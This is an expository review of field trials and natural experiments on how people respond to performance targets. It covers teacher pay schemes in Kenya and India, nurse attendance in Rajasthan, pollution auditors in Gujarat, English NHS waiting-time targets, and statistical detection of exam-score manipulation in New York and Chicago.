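Two school trials tested whether rewarding teachers for their pupils' scores improves learning or only raises scores. Both report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 similar schools. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared them with the other 50. The prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, and went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best or improved most on the district exams. To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the charity gave absent pupils a score of 15 in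 most subjects, below the 25 a pupil could expect from guessing.

By the second year the prize schools scored 0.22 SD higher on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exam, which cost families about $2, and a third came from better answers. The dropout rate didn't change. The charity also set its own exams, which had no prizes attached and were mostly without multiple-choice questions in the second year. The effect on these exams was close to zero. The gain on the formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended.

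The main change teachers made was to run more test-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved particularly on multiple-choice questions. The teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time. In a survey, 75% of them said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported getting about as much as pupils in the other schools.

It is arguable whether this was gaming. Persuading a child to sit an exam isn't cheating, and Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning got worse. They add that the scheme may have given poorer children exam practice that richer children already had. But sitting the exam did not in itself teach pupils anything. The penalty for absent pupils blocked one way of gaming the formula but made attendance on exam day the easiest way to raise the score.

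Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, reported a better result from a larger trial in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. They assigned 100 government schools to bonuses based on the results of each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees, then about $11, for each percentage point of average improvement in maths and language. In the first year, they earned nothing until the improvement reached 5 points. The planned average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

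After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 SD ahead in maths and 0.17 SD ahead in language. They were also 0.11 SD ahead in science and 0.18 SD ahead in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for signs of drilling and found few. Pupils gained about as much on new questions as on questions teachers could have seen in earlier tests, and about as much on unfamiliar questions as on textbook exercises. The one exception was the second-year language test, in which pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on others. The first-year results showed no gap just below the 5-point threshold, where the notch model predicts one. Two cases of cheating came to light in the second year, and the researchers excluded them from the bonuses and the analysis.

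The gains in science and social studies seem to have come from the gains in maths and language, the rewarded subjects. Once the analysis accounts for each pupil's improvement in maths and language, the bonus makes almost no further difference to science and social studies. A child who reads better can presumably learn more from a science textbook. In terms of the multitask model, the tasks supported each other.

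| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Reward | Prizes for the top schools | A bonus for each point of improvement |
| Who earned it | All eligible teachers in a winning school | Individual teachers or whole schools |
| Rewarded tests | Government exams, nearly all multiple choice | Tests by an outside firm, with mixed formats |
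| Effect on rewarded tests, year 2 | 0.14 SD | 0.27 SD in maths, 0.17 SD in language |
| Effect on unrewarded tests, year 2 | About zero | 0.11 SD in science, 0.18 SD in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |

Differences in exam attendance probably explain part of the contrast. In Kenya a fair number of enrolled pupils were skipping the government exam, so schools could do well simply by getting them to turn up. In Andhra Pradesh, outside teams brought the tests to the schools, and pupils in bonus schools were no more or less likely to miss them than pupils elsewhere. Without that easy improvement, teachers who wanted a bonus had to raise scores some other way. In bonus schools, 16% of teachers said they had held classes outside school hours, against 5% in the other schools.

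The tests also differed. Drilling for a multiple-choice exam can raise scores without much learning, but the Indian tests included questions designed to be hard to answer by rote.

The results may also have differed because of how the reward reached individual teachers. In Kenya, a teacher who worked harder had only a small effect on the school's average, and the school might not win anything. In Andhra Pradesh, every teacher could earn something for each extra point. Pupils there gained 0.28 SD over two years when bonuses depended on a teacher's own class, but 0.15 SD when bonuses depended on the whole school. Among children who spent all five years of primary school under the scheme, the effect of the whole-school bonus was no longer statistically significant, while those under individual bonuses were 0.52 SD ahead in science.

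Some of the contrast may not be real. The more precise estimate for Kenya's unrewarded exams has a margin of error of roughly an eighth of an SD either way, which only just excludes an effect as large as the one in Indian science. The Kenyan data also don't show a statistically significant difference between the rewarded and unrewarded exams. Glewwe and colleagues say they can't tell whether context, measurement or the design of the incentives explains the difference from India. *Pay by Design*, a later study of performance pay for teachers, points out that few studies directly compare one bonus design with another.

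The Indian result may also depend on how little pupils were learning before. An outside review, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Social Programs That Work Review* (2017), notes that pupils had answered only 18% of maths questions and 34% of language questions correctly before the scheme began. Two American trials from the same period, in New York and Tennessee, found performance pay for teachers had no effect on learning.

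### Nurses and their exempt days

Neither bonus scheme got more teachers to come to work. Banerjee and Duflo cite surveys in which over 24% of Indian teachers and over 40% of health workers were absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a trial that tried to reduce absence directly among government nurses in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. A non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses were at their health centres, and the government promised to punish the worst absentees.

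At first the scheme worked extremely well. After a few months, Banerjee and colleagues report, the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which they didn't have to be present. Eighteen months after the start, monitoring had no effect. The nurses didn't need to falsify the attendance record, because their supervisors could excuse any absence. The theory of targets tends to overlook this kind of gaming, by the people who apply the rule, because it usually assumes that the authority wants the target met. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them.

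In the same district, a trial in 113 informal schools used cameras to record teachers' attendance and tied their pay to it. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* reports that absences fell, pupils received about 30% more days of teaching and their test scores rose. The comparison with the nurses suggests that applying the rules strictly may matter, but the two trials also differed in the employer and the type of work.

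Attendance was also a poor proxy for care. The number of patients did not rise when more nurses came to work. On average, a centre had fewer than one patient at any given time, down from two or three a couple of years earlier. Strict enforcement would have improved the attendance figures but probably would not have led to much more health care.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

The trial closest to business regulation took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a breach could expect to lose the client. Outside testers of AI models may similarly fear losing access.

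Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories over two years. The rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The reform had several parts:

- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
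- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, the reported readings bunched just below the legal limit. The back-checks found no such cluster, and many true readings were well above the limit. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when 59% did.

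Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the factories in the reform than for the clients who paid them directly. Their behaviour changed with their incentives, which makes them reactive gamers in Bevan and Hood's terms. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

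Factories in the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers measured this in their own survey at the end of the trial, so auditors' reporting can't explain the fall. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Accurate reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was already willing to act on them.

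The trial tested the parts of the reform together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or with a fee too low to pay for proper work. Nor does it show that more checking always helps. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a further experiment in Gujarat, by many of the same researchers, in which the regulator inspected a random set of factories more often and compliance hardly improved. The researchers concluded that discretion, which had ruined the nurses' scheme, was useful here because the regulator's staff had already been using it to inspect the worst polluters. The extra inspections mostly reached factories that polluted less.

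### Short trials and small stakes

The findings depended a good deal on how long the researchers kept measuring. In Kenya the effect on the prize formula grew from 0.13 SD in the first year to 0.22 SD in the second, after some teachers had learned at the first awards ceremony that they had missed out on prizes because of absent pupils. Researchers who stopped studying the Rajasthan nurses after the first few months would have reported a success. If honest managers gradually learn to cheat, as Bevan and Hood suggest, that could take longer still. It would also require people to believe that the target is permanent, and the Kenyan teachers knew that theirs wasn't.

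The researchers also prevented some of the responses that a permanent scheme would allow. The Kenyan charity counted only pupils who had enrolled before the prizes began, so schools couldn't raise their scores by recruiting better pupils, and only teachers already working at the schools could win. In Andhra Pradesh the government agreed to keep teacher transfers to a minimum. These precautions make the results easier to interpret, but they would be hard to maintain for long in a national scheme.

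The rewards were also small. A student in the word game could make at most $14, and a Kenyan teacher might win a tea set. Larger rewards might have brought more real effort, more cheating or both, and Glewwe and colleagues raise both possibilities for their own scheme. The trials don't show how much of each to expect, because none of them varied the size of the reward while keeping the rest of the scheme the same.

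None of these experiments put teachers or managers at risk of dismissal for missing a number, as the English ambulance target did. The Rajasthan scheme came closest, but its punishments lapsed when officials excused the absences. Factories in Gujarat could face closure, but under existing law, and the trial changed who measured them while leaving the treatment of violators as it was. Researchers would be unlikely to get permission to threaten randomly chosen people with dismissal. Evidence on the effects of such threats therefore comes mainly from schemes that governments imposed for their own reasons, which have a comparison group only by luck.

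## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

Managers in the English National Health Service (NHS) could lose their jobs for missing a target. The rest of the UK became an unplanned comparison group in 1999, when the UK government handed responsibility for health services to new administrations in Scotland, Wales and, for some of the time, Northern Ireland. Health spending then grew quickly in all four countries, but only England publicly ranked its hospitals and punished the managers of the lowest-ranked ones.

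From 2001 to 2005 the English government gave NHS organisations, known as trusts, between zero and three stars every year. The ratings first covered hospitals and later added ambulance services and other types of trust. About 50 measures counted towards the stars, but a few "key targets" largely decided whether a trust failed. In *Naming and shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) report that six of the nine key targets for hospitals concerned waiting times. The other three covered the budget, cleanliness and the working lives of staff. The quality of treatment hardly counted. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

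The health secretary called the 12 hospital trusts that got no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper gave two pages to the "bosses running Britain's worst hospitals". Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

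Publicity alone probably explains some of the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin describe a controlled study of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers published ratings of some hospitals, sent others their ratings privately and gave the rest no report. The hospitals with published ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They didn't lose or gain patients as a result, so managers seem to have been protecting their reputations. In England the ratings always came with a threat to managers' jobs, and nobody has separated the effect of publicity from the effect of that threat.

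### Waiting for an operation

Long waits for planned surgery had been a grievance for decades. The government set a maximum wait in England of 18 months by March 2001, then lowered it in steps to 6 months by December 2005. According to Bevan and Hood, virtually nobody on an English waiting list in March 2003 had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The Scottish figure may be too low, because Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients.

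These figures come from the organisations under pressure to meet the targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) instead used the records that hospitals create for each patient they treat, which give the dates of the decision to admit and of admission. It compared the change in waiting times in England after 2000 with the change in Scotland over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. If English waits would otherwise have followed the Scottish trend, any gap between the two changes is the effect of the targets.

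On this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which nine patients in ten did not exceed, by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Most of the gap opened because waits in Scotland got longer. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and barely changed in England. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that English waits would also have grown without the targets. Propper and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such regime, had much the same trend as Scotland. Waiting times in England and Scotland had also moved in parallel before the policy, except for some early improvement among the longest English waits.

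The multitask model predicts that hospitals under this pressure would neglect other work. Propper and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Planned admissions from the waiting list rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and the study found no effect on emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. The share of all patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%. For heart attacks it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8%. Shorter queues for planned surgery are unlikely to have helped heart-attack patients survive, and English hospitals closer to missing their targets had no better or worse death rates than the rest. The mortality figures are therefore better evidence against a large hidden loss of quality than evidence that the targets saved lives.

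The study also compared English hospitals by the share of their waiting patients who would pass the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When this share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%, but hospitals also suspended more patients and removed more from the list. Staff suspended patients they had recorded as medically unfit or unavailable, and time spent suspended did not count towards the wait. Compared with a hospital under little pressure (10th percentile), one under heavy pressure (90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter, removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more.

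Some of those removals were probably overdue, since lists included people who had died or gone elsewhere for treatment. Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals either reflected better management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. But they concede that some of the people removed may never have received hospital treatment. The study's health measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they can't show whether those people came to harm.

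Besley and colleagues made a similar comparison with Wales, where hospital managers believed that failure brought extra money. For an English trust with a waiting list of typical size, they estimate that the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits beyond those limits, and that the 9-month target cut the number of people waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67%. They also found some evidence that hospitals initially reordered patients to meet particular targets, which raised the average wait. Propper and colleagues found no sign of reordering and a lower average wait. Both studies found that the targets reduced the longest waits, so that finding is safer than those on reordering and the average wait.

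Later events in Scotland also support this conclusion. The London School of Economics's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland eventually matched England's performance after strengthening accountability against its own targets. The LSE wrote this to publicise research by Gwyn Bevan, who had helped to develop the star ratings while on secondment to the health inspectorate and is an author of three of the studies used here. His work records the gaming as fully as the gains, but Propper's group provides a useful check, having independently reached a similar result on waiting times.

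None of these comparisons could have revealed the harm done at one major hospital's eye clinic. The hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to its clinical incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the parliamentary committee that reported the case in 2003 thought the true number was probably higher. The recorded waiting times for new patients could still have been accurate. Loss of sight doesn't appear in death rates either, so the reassuring mortality results are little guide to harm of this kind.

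Nobody knows how common such cases were, because no one systematically audited the figures. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which checks central government spending, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of them, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. In 2002 the Audit Commission, then responsible for auditing NHS bodies in England, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to examine the figures closely, because an audit could only have made an apparent success look worse.

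### Ambulances under the same target in four countries

The eight-minute ambulance target allows a closer comparison because all four countries adopted it, although Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines. England met it on average from 2003. Each of the other countries reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time, a result that would have earned an English service zero stars. When the Welsh service missed the 75% target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005, and the service missed both. Spending doesn't explain the difference, because auditors found that Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural English services did and got slower responses.

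English ambulance services improved where the penalties were heavy. Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, the number of services that met the eight-minute target for the most urgent calls rose from 13 to 22 of 31, while the number that reached enough of the less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes fell from 18 to 11. The second standard was also part of the star ratings but carried much less weight. The fall could reflect growing demand as well as a shift of crews towards the calls that mattered most for the ratings, and Bevan and Hamblin's figures can't separate the two.

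The inspectors tested the jumps at eight minutes in the ambulance records by using the number of responses in each interval between seven and eight minutes to predict how many there should have been between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the recorded number fell outside the range that chance would explain. But the worst "corrections" were at most 6 points, which was small compared with gains of up to 20 points at some services.

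That limit applies only to altered times. Services could also change which calls counted, because each service decided for itself which calls were immediately life-threatening. The share of emergency calls put in the top category ranged from under 10% at some services to over 50% at others. Staff at many services alleged that controllers graded calls according to whether a crew could arrive in time, or regraded them afterwards. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once in their original reviews. But in 2006 a government audit prompted by whistle-blowers found that six of 31 services had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency after the job was done.

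Fast arrival was supposed to save people in cardiac arrest, so an obvious independent check was to measure how many regained a pulse. Bevan and Hamblin recommend that measure, but the star ratings never included it. English crews probably reached many urgent patients sooner, but the number of lives this saved is therefore unknown. Gaming also continued after it was exposed. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service, which inspectors had named as one of the worst offenders, changed the times of nearly 600 top-category calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

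### Four hours in the emergency department

One target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer emergency patients within four hours of their arrival. It has the strongest evidence of a benefit to patients, but it is also the most plainly gamed. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* calls it arguably the best-known target in the NHS. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. From April to June 2004, 5.3% did, even though more people were using the service.

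Hospitals achieved this partly by working faster and partly by other means that Bevan and Hood list. Doctors reported that managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Under a related target, hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they had decided to admit, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

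Patients reported longer waits than hospitals did. In the 2004/05 survey, 77% said they had spent less than four hours in the department, while the official figure was 96%. Two years earlier, 69% had said so, when the official figure for most hospitals was 90%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and some hospitals' recording systems were more than ten years old, so the gap doesn't show how much hospitals lied. The gap was about 20 points in both years, and the survey figure rose by 8 points in between. The survey is therefore independent confirmation that waits got shorter, but not that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department.

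*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) addresses the more important question of whether hurrying helped patients, using visits to English emergency departments in 2011–12 and 2012–13. By then the required level was 95%. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient who stayed over four hours, roughly twice what it earned from treating one. Computer screens changed colour as patients neared the limit. More than a tenth of all patients left the department in the last ten minutes before four hours.

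Gruber and colleagues had no comparison group, because the target covered all of England and there were no systematic records from before it, so they estimated its effect from the bunching of departures. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving at each point up to three hours and after 400 minutes, then extended it across the gap to estimate when patients would have left without the target. By this estimate, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whom staff got out before four hours instead of after left 59 minutes sooner.

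Some of the patients who left between three and four hours would have left then anyway, while others would have stayed longer without the target. To estimate the target's effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate to expect from that mixture, using patients who stayed past four hours as a guide to how the hurried patients would have fared. The actual death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. After a year the difference was about 0.3 points. That was only 3% of deaths by then, mainly because many more patients had died of other causes. The version that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye published in 2023 gives the same figures for waiting times and 30-day deaths.

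These findings would be wrong if staff had picked healthier patients to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested for that by comparing patients on facts the hospital couldn't influence. The hurried patients did not differ noticeably in age or in how often they had come by ambulance. They had slightly more previous illness, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Staff also had little room to choose, since a typical department had only three or four patients nearing the limit at any moment and about as many doctors. The test can't rule out that staff chose patients based on something missing from the records.

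False discharge times threaten the result less than one might expect. Staff who recorded 3 hours 59 minutes for a patient who left at 4 hours 20 minutes would have added to the spike, but the deaths come from official death records. If the spike had consisted entirely of false entries, and staff had chosen more or less at random whose times to alter, the estimated effect on deaths should have been close to zero.

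The target also led to admissions that patients probably didn't need. The chance of being admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The extra admissions raised the cost per patient by about 5% but brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. Gruber and colleagues think many were placeholders to avoid breaching the target. They compared 36 groups of diagnoses to find out whether the admissions or the shorter waits had saved lives. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits had fallen most, and extra admissions made no difference. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the research institute where two of the researchers worked, adds that the gains were largest for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, and absent for several cancers, where an hour matters less.

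The IFS estimates that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. It gets this figure by applying the 0.3-point difference to roughly five million visits, so a small error in the estimated difference would change the total by thousands. The study also measures only the deadline's effect in hospitals that had already reorganised around it. It can't show whether the improvement of 2002 to 2004 saved lives, or how much harm the ambulance queues caused.

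### Stafford Hospital

Critics of NHS targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into it, which reported in 2010 and 2013. Witnesses told the inquiries that between 2005 and 2009 staff left patients without food, water or help to reach the toilet, and that some lay in soiled sheets. In the emergency department, receptionists with no medical training decided which patients were urgent.

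The four-hour target was directly involved in some of this. Emergency staff testified that they feared losing their jobs if they breached it. Doctors interrupted their care of seriously ill patients to treat minor cases close to the limit. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, described how staff routinely falsified waiting times.

Neglect on the wards had other causes, mainly a shortage of nurses. In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts. Its board wanted to balance the budget and qualify as a foundation trust, which would give it more independence. It gained that status in 2008. Francis concluded that the board had put access targets, finances and foundation status ahead of acceptable care. He also blamed a culture that tolerated poor standards, senior doctors who kept out of management, and outside bodies that failed to act on warnings or share them.

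Financial balance was also a measured requirement, so the cuts can't be entirely separated from government by numerical targets. But the cuts would have left the wards short of nurses even without a limit on emergency waits. Most other English hospitals with the same four-hour target did not fail in this way, so the target alone can't have caused the failure.

Stafford's death rate might have raised the alarm sooner. It was well above what its mix of patients predicted, but the trust's managers attributed this mainly to errors in how staff coded diagnoses. Newspapers later used the same statistics to claim that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly. Francis warned against inferring any number of avoidable deaths from them. They were still a good reason to inspect the wards, which the regulator eventually did.

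### The standard since 2010

The government lowered the required share from 98% to 95% in 2010, and hospitals as a whole last met it in 2015. By December 2019 their figure had fallen to 79.8%. NHS England, which runs the service, proposed replacing the standard with several measures, including the average wait and the time to treatment for the most serious conditions. IFS warned that the time-to-treatment measure could miss patients whose illness is hard to diagnose on arrival, and that hospitals might adjust diagnoses to suit it. Black (2022) argued in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that the standard should be kept because waits well beyond four hours lead to more deaths among patients who need admission.

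The four-hour standard remained in place, but in December 2022 hospitals got only 65% of patients through their emergency departments within four hours. NHS England then set lower interim goals of 76% for March 2024 and 78% for March 2025. Hospitals missed both, reaching about 75% in March 2025, and the goal for March 2026 was again 78%. These interim goals moved the target closer to what hospitals can deliver, much as Wales did with its ambulance target.

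The mortality estimate comes from years when most hospitals met the target or came close, and staff worked to prevent the occasional wait of more than four hours. When a quarter of patients wait longer than that, a hospital can raise its percentage within the limit fastest by speeding up treatment for people with minor injuries. Treating someone who has already waited five hours does not improve that percentage, though that patient may be in the most danger.

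## Statistical traces of manipulation in schools, air monitoring and vehicle tests

Gruber and colleagues worked out the effect of the four-hour target from the bunching of departures just before the limit. Other researchers have used the same approach to find manipulation in records that nobody had admitted altering, including school exam results and air-quality reports. It is much less useful for vehicle tests, because carmakers could alter the car rather than the recorded results. The evidence against carmakers came from measuring cars a second time, on the road.

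### From a spike to an estimate

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 65, and about 100 students would normally get each score near it. We would expect about 500 students to score between 60 and 64 and about 100 to score exactly 65. If there are 300 in each group instead, the lower group has 200 fewer students than expected and the group at the pass mark has 200 more. Markers most likely raised the scores of 200 of the 500 students who had narrowly failed, or 40% of them.

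In practice nobody knows the normal numbers, so researchers estimate them in three steps:

1. They decide how far from the threshold manipulation could plausibly reach.
2. They leave out the results in that range, fit a smooth curve to all the others, and extend the curve across the gap.
3. They count how far the real numbers fall short of the curve on the unfavourable side and exceed it on the favourable side.

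If people simply moved results across the line, the shortfall and the excess should be about the same size, as the notch model predicts.

The first step often involves some guesswork. For example, a researcher can't tell from tax rules how far people will shift their reported income to stay on the right side of a threshold, though exam rules can be more helpful.

### Generous marking in New York

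High-school students in New York State must pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, and for years thresholds at 55 and 65 determined which diploma a student could get. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. In maths and science, the state told them to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64. The rule was meant to improve accuracy, but it applied only to papers that had just failed.

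*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2003–04 and 2009–10. The researchers used the re-marking rules to set the range of scores in which manipulation was likely. For English exams, they extended the range a few points above the pass mark because one extra point on an essay typically added four to the final score, so a teacher who wanted to pass a student with 63 would typically have to award 67.

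Teachers manipulated an estimated 44% of the scores close enough to a threshold for a small change to matter, or nearly 6% of all the exams. The shortfall of scores below the thresholds closely matched the excess above them.

Students couldn't have produced the spike by aiming for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart for converting raw points into final scores. Honest re-marking doesn't explain it either, because markers correcting errors would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, and would have had no reason to stop at the pass mark. In maths and science, nearly all the extra papers were at exactly 55 or 65. Younger pupils in the city also took tests with important cut-offs, but the state marked those centrally, and there was no spike in their scores.

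Teachers don't seem to have done this to protect their schools or earn more money. The manipulation rate was 60% before the federal and city governments began holding schools accountable for results, and 42% afterwards. It was practically the same in schools that had met the federal requirements and schools that had missed them. A randomised trial in the city offered some schools bonuses that depended partly on Regents results, and their teachers manipulated slightly fewer scores than teachers in the other schools (41% against 44%). Dee and colleagues conclude, mainly by ruling out other explanations, that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. This fits the evidence, and if it is right, a threshold can produce widespread manipulation even when the people doing it have nothing to gain themselves.

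Manipulation also depended on who did the marking. A subject department's past rate predicted its later rate well if the same teachers were still there, but hardly at all if they had all left.

Two newspapers reported the spike in February 2011, and a state official acknowledged that the department had known about it for some time. That May, the state banned re-marking. A year later, about half the city's high schools tried having teachers from other schools mark their exams at central sites.

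| Share of scores near 65 that teachers manipulated | June 2010 | June 2011, after the ban | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | 73% | 17% | About zero |
| Other schools | 62% | 13% | 12% |

By June 2013 all the schools used central marking and the manipulation had disappeared. The ban therefore removed most of it and central marking removed the rest, but nobody knows whether central marking alone would have been enough.

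These reforms also made it possible to find out who had benefited. Dee and colleagues compared the later records of students near the pass mark, before and after 2011, with those of students safely above it. By their estimates, of every 100 students who failed because teachers stopped raising scores:

- about 50 retook the exam, passed it and graduated with an ordinary diploma
- about 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway
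- about 17 never passed and lost a diploma they would otherwise have received
- about 10 retook the exam, passed it and went on to complete advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped

Manipulation had therefore helped the 17 and held back the 10, who evidently did better when they had to learn the material properly. The margin of error on the estimate for the 10 is about as large as the effect. Across the city, manipulation added about 1,000 graduates a year and raised the graduation rate by one percentage point.

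Teachers were less likely to give the extra points to Black and Hispanic students, and to students with many absences or a record of bad behaviour, than to others with similar scores near a threshold. These groups still received more help overall, because more of their members scored near a threshold.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

If a teacher changes answers throughout a class, regardless of each pupil's score, the distribution of scores won't necessarily show a spike. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, therefore looked for other signs of cheating in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on an annual multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

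One sign of cheating was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year followed by unusually little progress the next, as would happen if the pupils hadn't really learned anything. The other was an improbable pattern of answers, such as 15 weak pupils all getting the same five hard questions right at the end of the test. Either can happen without cheating, but the two are only weakly related in classrooms where nobody cheats, so few of those classrooms should show both.

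Jacob and Levitt measured how unusual answers were related to suspicious scores in classrooms with moderately unusual answers, where they expected little cheating. They used this relationship to predict how many of the classrooms with the strangest answers would also have suspicious scores. The actual number was much higher, and they attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on how strictly they defined unusual answers and suspicious scores.

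To test the method, they shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes, and it found no cheating in them. They also altered answer sheets to simulate cheating. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the changes only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, it still missed the changes over 40% of the time. When they simulated an excellent teacher whose pupils made gains of that size, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time. It therefore rarely flags good teachers but misses a lot of moderate cheating, so the estimate is probably too low.

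The best evidence that the method works came in spring 2002, when the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose over 100 classrooms and retest them under supervision a few weeks after the ordinary test. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year on the ordinary test, about twice the city average of 14.3, but only 12.6 points on the retest. Classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the ordinary test and 21.1 on the retest. The city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

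Cheating in Chicago, unlike in New York, increased with pressure on schools. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could close a school that didn't improve and dismiss or reassign the staff. The city also began holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. In classes well below average, each of these policies raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes well above average, which faced little risk of these penalties, showed no significant change. Cheating was about two-thirds less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

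The cities may differ because one act feels more dishonest than the other. Marking an essay requires judgement, and a teacher can easily believe that a student with 64 deserves another point. Rubbing out a wrong answer and filling in the right one is forgery, and people may need a stronger motive to do it. Neither study tests this directly, but Dee and colleagues found less manipulation than usual on a New York chemistry exam that was entirely multiple-choice.

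### More attention for pupils near the line

A school can also improve its pass rate honestly, by choosing which pupils to help. If the pass mark is 65, extra lessons might raise a pupil from 58 to 66. The same lessons might raise another pupil from 30 to 38, which is just as much learning but doesn't add a pass. A pupil who already scores 80 doesn't need the lessons to pass.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that reading and maths scores in Chicago rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest, after the reforms of 1996 and again after the federal No Child Left Behind law took effect in 2002. The gains can be real, and a school that reports them hasn't falsified anything, but the pupils least likely to pass lose out. This is a form of output distortion in which teachers neglect some pupils rather than some tasks.

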